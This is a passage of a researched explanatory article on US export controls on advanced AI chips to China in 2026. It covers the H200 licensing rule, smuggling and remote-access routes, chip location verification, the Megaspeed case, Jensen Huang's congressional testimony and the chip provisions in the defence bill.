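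BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Before that, it had started from the presumption that it would refuse a licence for an H200. It now judges each application on its merits, provided that the chip stays within two limits:

- **Calculating power.** BIS multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The result must be below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the B200 about 36,000.
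- **Memory bandwidth.** This must be below 6.5 terabytes per second, which also admits the H200 and excludes the B200.

With the second limit, BIS recognised Moolenaar's point about inference, but set the limit high enough to allow a much better chip than the one he had opposed. Nvidia may send China at most half the volume of a product that it sells to American customers. According to the committee's 2026 report, exporters must also screen their customers, control remote access, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and certify that the sales will not reduce American supply. Because the chips enter the country for that test, the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff rather than as a tax on exports.

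In his late January 2026 letter about DeepSeek, Moolenaar used the rule's ban on military use to argue against the sales. He opposed Trump, a fellow Republican, on the H20, the revenue share and the H200, but he has directed most of his criticism at Nvidia and the Commerce Department, even though Trump announced the H200 decision himself. In his November 2026 interview, he backed the ban on Blackwell and Rubin sales but asked why export controls were "so adamantly opposed by Commerce", according to the House Select Committee on China.

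### How many H200s reached China

The US approved far more chips than were delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, and all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military.

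Those approvals support Moolenaar's complaint about customer checks. A company's place on the Pentagon's list is a reason for slow and careful review, even though it does not prove that the company will give its chips to the PLA. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

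However, the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which issued its own import permissions case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries only in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in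 Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

In early December 2026 the H200 therefore remains legal to sell with a licence, though Nvidia is not selling it. Blackwell and Rubin remain prohibited. The committee's 2026 report lists weaker chips such as the L20 and L2 as another lawful route, but says their sales have been relatively limited. It nonetheless covers these routes under the heading "China lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips". In spring 2026 that claim was mostly a forecast based on the 400,000 H200s that Beijing had reportedly cleared, few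 of which had arrived by July.

### The case for exports

Lutnick defended the H20 decision in July 2025 by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. Jensen Huang has argued that a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that America benefits if they build on an American platform.

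The second argument, made by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, is that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and with it the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad. The third is that sales to China pay for American jobs and research. When Trump approved the H200, Nvidia said that selling it to vetted commercial customers "strikes a thoughtful balance".

The committee's own research supports part of the first argument. It found that most Chinese companies still depend on CUDA and that Chinese alternatives are incompatible with one another. But keeping those companies dependent requires Beijing's cooperation, and China has restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200 while promoting its own chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor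 industry association, described American chips as a step towards Chinese ones, saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Whether exports hold Huawei back depends on how many chips Huawei can make. American officials estimated that it could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would produce enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That estimate leaves out foreign memory that Chinese companies import or have stockpiled, so actual output could be higher.

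James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, but that can happen even during a severe shortage if few foreign chips get in. The applications to export 3.4 million American chips in six months, even if some were speculative, suggest that demand was many times what Chinese factories could supply. Huawei could probably sell everything it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market. In the short term, H200 sales would therefore mostly add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a protected market encourages investment in new factories, but Beijing can protect that market without American export controls.

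The argument about research funding has become weaker. Nvidia reported that its revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Faisal puts its sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion that quarter, about 2 per cent of the total. A reopened Chinese market would be worth much more than that, but Nvidia already has plenty of money for research.

Moolenaar's committee also argues that each H200 made for China uses scarce parts and manufacturing capacity that could have gone to an American buyer's chip. TSMC has limited capacity to package AI chips, and all three large makers of high-bandwidth memory warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply. Nvidia has said that licensed sales to China would not affect its American customers, and the January rule requires exporters to certify this. That could be true of existing orders even if these shortages limited how many chips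 Nvidia could make in total.

### Chipmaking machines

If China's weakness is manufacturing, the machines that make chips may matter more than the chips themselves. In October 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a study of sales of these machines to China. In November 2024, the committee had requested information from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It then added up their sales to China, using each company's own financial year.

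Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of the companies' combined sales. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. China accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's sales of DUV machines in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022. DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon and are one generation behind ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV).

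Most of these sales were legal. Chipmakers also use such machines to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the $38 billion is not a measure of spending on AI. The committee criticized the rules. For many tools, the controls apply only to named Chinese companies or factories, so an unlisted factory can buy tools that a listed one cannot. American, Dutch and Japanese rules also differ, so foreign toolmakers could sell to some Chinese companies that their American competitors had to refuse.

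The committee recommended countrywide controls on chipmaking machines that China cannot make itself, restrictions on components that would help it build them, and closer alignment with allies. Its model was the ban on EUV machines, which the Dutch government has kept since the first Trump administration pressed for it in 2019. China still cannot mass-produce 5-nanometre chips, which are a generation more advanced than those from its best production lines.

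Tokyo Electron's American president, Mark Dougherty, said that sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and supported more coordination between governments. American toolmakers have long complained that controls give business to foreign rivals when allies do not match them. The committee's proposals were partly a response to this complaint. Another objection is that controls speed up the replacement of foreign tools with Chinese ones. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to Chinese-language press reports that the committee cites. But Beijing was also pushing chipmakers to buy local tools, so the rise cannot be attributed to the controls alone.

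### China's dependence on Western supply

The committee's 2026 report concludes that without Western machines, memory, offshore computing and stolen model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". According to the Institute for Progress figures behind the report, the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, after adjusting for quality. They made about 3,090 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2025, but the think tank expected the American lead to fall to 70 times in 2026. Such a large drop in one year suggests that China's memory shortage may not last.

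The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence. The report shows that China depends on Western supply now, but not what its companies would do without it. They have already responded to scarcity by building models that need less computing. The report also says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has yet to make advanced processors in volume, but it also describes Chinese factories that use upgraded DUV machines to sustain 7-nanometre production for phones and AI chips.

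Those upgrades explain why the committee cares about servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant repairs, spare parts and software updates, so a government can restrict their use long after the sale by blocking these. Inspections, by contrast, require Chinese permission, and American officials must wait weeks or months for an escorted factory visit.

The report identified another route through foreign chip factories. BIS presumes that an advanced processor needs a licence, but a Chinese designer could avoid that presumption by keeping a chip below 30 billion transistors and leaving out high-bandwidth memory. BIS narrowed these exceptions in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

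### The bills in Congress

Moolenaar first tried to put chip limits into law by backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and negotiators removed it. In his November 2026 interview, Moolenaar still demanded that American companies have "first access".

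The AI OVERWATCH Act is stricter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The version Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, such as the H200.

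The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to match American controls, after which Washington would use its own rules to restrict sales by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Moolenaar's committee wanted to ban the servicing of restricted tools in advanced Chinese factories, but negotiators softened this to let toolmakers do the work with American permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and an outright servicing ban would have affected machines it had already sold.

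Congressional leaders have agreed to include both bills in the final defence package, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed on 3 December. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one. Beijing denounced the three measures in July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The SCALE Act, the bill closest to Moolenaar's rolling threshold, is not among the three.

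## Chip smuggling, offshore data centres and the 2026 questioning of Nvidia

Chinese developers can use Nvidia's best chips without a licensed sale to China. Some buy smuggled chips. Others rent computing time in data centres abroad, which American rules have mostly allowed because no chip enters China. Companies outside China that have Chinese owners or founders can also buy chips in their own names, sometimes without a licence. The case Moolenaar cites most often, that of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, may involve all three methods.

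### How many chips each route supplies

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because the trade is hidden. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

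SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the estimate of DeepSeek's chips, estimates that there are enough restricted chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a Blackwell chip needs about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s or 750,000 Blackwells. That is close to the 879,000 chips the Commerce Department approved for sale to China in six months, few of which had arrived by July. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has mattered far more than licensed H200 sales. But the firm sells its detailed data to clients, and outsiders cannot easily check the total.

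No reliable public total exists for remote access, only reports of individual deals. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 2,300 Blackwell chips went to a data centre in Jakarta for the Shanghai company INF Tech to use over the internet. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. At 2 kilowatts each, those would draw about 72 megawatts, a twentieth of SemiAnalysis's figure, but ByteDance is only one customer.

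Sales to foreign companies with Chinese owners are the hardest to count. Since October 2023, any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, has needed a licence to buy restricted chips anywhere in the world. A Singapore company with Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent can fall outside that rule. Its purchases may appear in one estimate as legal sales to Singapore, in another as remote access by Chinese customers and, if the chips later move to China, in a third as smuggling. Adding the estimates together would count some chips twice.

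### How a chip can prove where it is

Exporters and officials have relied largely on paperwork and site visits, which a determined smuggler can defeat. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors allege the group filled a warehouse with dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

Location verification checks the chip itself. Suppose that a company has exported a chip to Johor, in southern Malaysia, and that a trusted server stands in nearby Singapore:

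1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and stops the clock.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches Singapore 3 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

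The test is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from southern China, or from a chip in Johor with a slow connection. A chip that never replies may be in China or switched off. Either result gives investigators a reason to visit, and servers in more places would narrow the possibilities. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents all its computing power to a Chinese company would pass.

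### The Chip Security Act and the argument about back doors

Moolenaar was an original co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Democrat Bill Foster of Illinois introduced in the House in May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced a Senate version a few days earlier. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on restricted AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study whether to require further security features.

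Nvidia objected to governments putting hidden controls into hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a single weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over alleged flaws in the H20 and had cited American proposals to track chips, so Nvidia faced a real commercial risk.

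Nvidia's objection is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against the test described above, which needs only a signed reply and gives nobody control of the chip. Nvidia undercut the objection in December 2025, when it confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. That software is optional, though, and smugglers presumably wouldn't install it. The objection still applies to the further features that the departments would study, since Congress could later require something more intrusive.

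### The Remote Access Security Act

American export law was written to cover the movement of goods. The Commerce Department has generally not treated selling someone time on a chip in Malaysia as an export, because the chip does not move. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would change the law so that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence when a foreign customer uses a controlled chip over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

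The bill would give BIS a power but not specify how broadly to use it. BIS could restrict only the training of large models by Chinese companies, or much more. Cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are and what those customers are computing, which is difficult when a customer can rent through an intermediary.

Much offshore use was lawful by design, and supporters reasonably argue that the chips stay outside China, an American or allied company earns the revenue, and the owner can cut off a customer who causes concern. Smuggled chips offer none of these advantages. However, a customer can train a model in Malaysia and then copy the finished weights to China, and cutting off access to the chips will not bring the weights back. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, write in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for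 Congress* (2026) that Washington has been "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and that American officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Police in Singapore were investigating it too. Nvidia said at the time that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had been diverted.

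Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that year. Moolenaar has since complained that the government did less than Nvidia. In an interview on 15 November 2026, he said that Commerce had failed to update the Entity List for a year, and that Megaspeed belonged on it because it was "partnering with Alibaba", which the Pentagon designates a Chinese military company (House Select Committee on China). Because this argument is about whom Megaspeed served, it would hold even if no chips had entered China.

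In the same interview he said that Megaspeed had been "able to access over $12 billion of high-end chips". Huang later put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). Chips that Megaspeed rented or bought from others might explain some of the gap, but Moolenaar did not say how he arrived at his figure.

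The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026 because of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang has acknowledged having an affair. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, no one has charged her with an offence, and Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026). The relationship matters to the inquiry because Jensen Huang ran the company that supplied her employer, and because Moolenaar wants to know whether she obtained confidential information or influenced Nvidia's position on export controls.

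Huang resigned as chief executive. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links to a report of the resignation dated 12 November, but NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) gives the date as 23 November. He returned by the end of the month, after Trump vouched for him. The administration had offered to tell Nvidia's board that his return would not endanger national security and that he had not broken the law, even though the investigation of Megaspeed was still open. Huang testified that the offer came in a phone call from Vice President JD Vance.

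The government also tightened its rules that month. BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips, which covers data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. The rule addresses part of the same problem as the Remote Access Security Act, but lacks the permanence of a statute. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also restricted seven Asian companies. On 30 November, the day before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

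### What Huang told the House

On 1 December the Select Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang under oath and behind closed doors for about 11 hours. Moolenaar and the Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Florida Republican Brian Mast, each issued a summary that evening. The two chairmen released the 253-page transcript on 4 December with more summaries. The table compares some of their descriptions of his testimony with Huang's words.

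| Subject | The chairmen's description | Huang's words |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Moolenaar: Huang "dropped his longstanding argument" that it is "fake news" | "I see reports of it. And I'm not denying it." |
| His security clearance | Select Committee: he has "no idea what type" he holds | "I'm not certain, sir." |
| Selling to Alibaba | Select Committee: he would sell to "a company involved in a genocide" if it were legal | "If it's legal for us to do so, we would do so." |
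| Chinese training on Blackwell chips | Both chairmen: he does not know whether Nvidia is helping | "I don't know for a fact. I have no direct knowledge." |
| Alice Huang's access to his devices | Foreign Affairs: she had "unmonitored access" at least once | "I don't believe so", then "Yes" to a narrower question |

Moolenaar's description of the smuggling answer is accurate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) goes further, saying Huang admitted there was evidence of smuggling, when he had said only that he had seen reports of it. Huang also defended Megaspeed, testifying that as far as he knew it "did not divert chips to China", according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

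The largest difference concerns the devices. Huang first said he did not believe Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to them. He then agreed that, in Shanghai in about 2024, he had fallen asleep or left the room while she could reach a computer and a phone holding confidential Nvidia information. This shows that she had an opportunity, which is serious for the head of a company like Nvidia, but not that she used it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) nevertheless stated the access as fact. In a release three days later, the committee said more carefully that she "could have had access".

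The committee also gave differing accounts of whether Huang knew of Chinese intelligence's interest in Nvidia's technology, reporting on 1 December that he was "not aware" of it and on 4 December that he did not recall whether he was aware. Similarly, it first said that he could not recall how much revenue came from Megaspeed, although he gave a rough figure of a few billion dollars.

The question about Alibaba concerned chips that might be used to recognise the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China whose treatment the US government calls genocide. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) concludes that Huang's answer "shows no concern for human rights". That conclusion is harsh but has some basis, because Huang was treating legality as the only test. His answer also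 helps Moolenaar's case for legislation, since if Nvidia will sell whatever the law allows, any limits on its sales have to come from the law.

According to IANS, Huang added during the Blackwell exchange that Chinese companies can use American cloud providers in Southeast Asia, and that those providers have Blackwell chips. The chairmen's summary omits this. He was describing ordinary remote access, which was largely legal and would not be detected by any location check. Huang also testified that selling Blackwell chips directly to China would be good for America.

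Moolenaar had asked in November how far Alice Huang had influenced Nvidia's views on export controls. Jensen Huang testified that she had never lobbied him to oppose tighter controls or to press the president to allow H200 or Blackwell sales. His denial answers Moolenaar's question directly, though it does not settle the matter. Moolenaar's statement of 1 December (House Select Committee on China) does not mention this testimony.

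That statement also leaves out Huang's dealings with the administration, which Democrats raised. Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a month before the president allowed H200 sales. Huang said the donation and the decision were unrelated. He also said he had exchanged texts with Trump and Lutnick and routinely deleted messages, but could not recall whether he had deleted those.

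The chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", and accused Huang of "willful blindness". A witness under oath has good reason to avoid guessing, and the count does not distinguish trivial questions from important ones. Still, Huang could not say why Nvidia had stopped selling to a customer worth billions of dollars, and told the committees he learned of the decision only afterwards.

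### Nvidia's lawyer and its defence

Huang repeatedly referred questions about compliance to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whom the committees interviewed on 2 December. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on China that evening, Moolenaar said Teter "could not answer questions about the Alice Huang smuggling ring". Moolenaar spoke of the ring as proven, though American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating the allegations. He also said Teter was "unable to give straight answers", but when he and Mast released the transcript on 7 December, they wrote that they had "appreciated Tim Teter's candor".

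Some of Teter's testimony was damaging. He takes loaned devices to China, and when asked about Jensen Huang's personal ones he replied, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). The chairmen say his testimony also raised the question of whether Nvidia had acted improperly for Alice Huang by contacting the US government after she asked about Singapore's investigation. They also say Nvidia helped Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips. Helping a customer meet the terms of a legal sale is normal business, so the question about Alice Huang deserves more attention.

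Moolenaar also said Teter had revealed a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" not to move critical technology to the United States, as a condition of Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. China's market regulator approved the purchase in 2020 with public conditions. A secret promise about where Nvidia could manufacture would be separate from those conditions, and would concern Chinese leverage over Nvidia more than chip smuggling.

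Huang told the committees that he believed Nvidia had complied with every export-control and national security law, that it had found no evidence of smuggling on its visits to Megaspeed, and that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He said he never believed Alice Huang was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her. Chips pass through server makers, data centres and cloud companies after Nvidia sells them, and he said this left "too many points of leakages".

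Huang repeated the supply-chain argument publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. It explains why Nvidia cannot guarantee where every chip ends up, but it is also a good argument for location verification, which keeps working after a chip changes hands. The site visits are weaker evidence than Nvidia suggests, because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case. The visits also could not show whether Megaspeed's remote customers were Chinese or whether serving them was legal.

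### The defence bill

After both interviews, Moolenaar concluded that Congress had to pass export controls before the end of the year. He wants them in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, though the AI OVERWATCH Act would also restrict remote access.

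In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The scandal made weakening the provisions much harder. In late November many Republicans signalled that they would join Democrats in supporting tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. After the interview, Moolenaar noted that Huang had begun "moderating his opposition" to legislation against smuggling.

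Faisal reported on 4 December that leaders could release the text of the defence package within days, now that they had Tim Scott's approval. Both chambers must still pass the bill and Trump must sign it. It would reduce his freedom to bargain with Beijing over chips.
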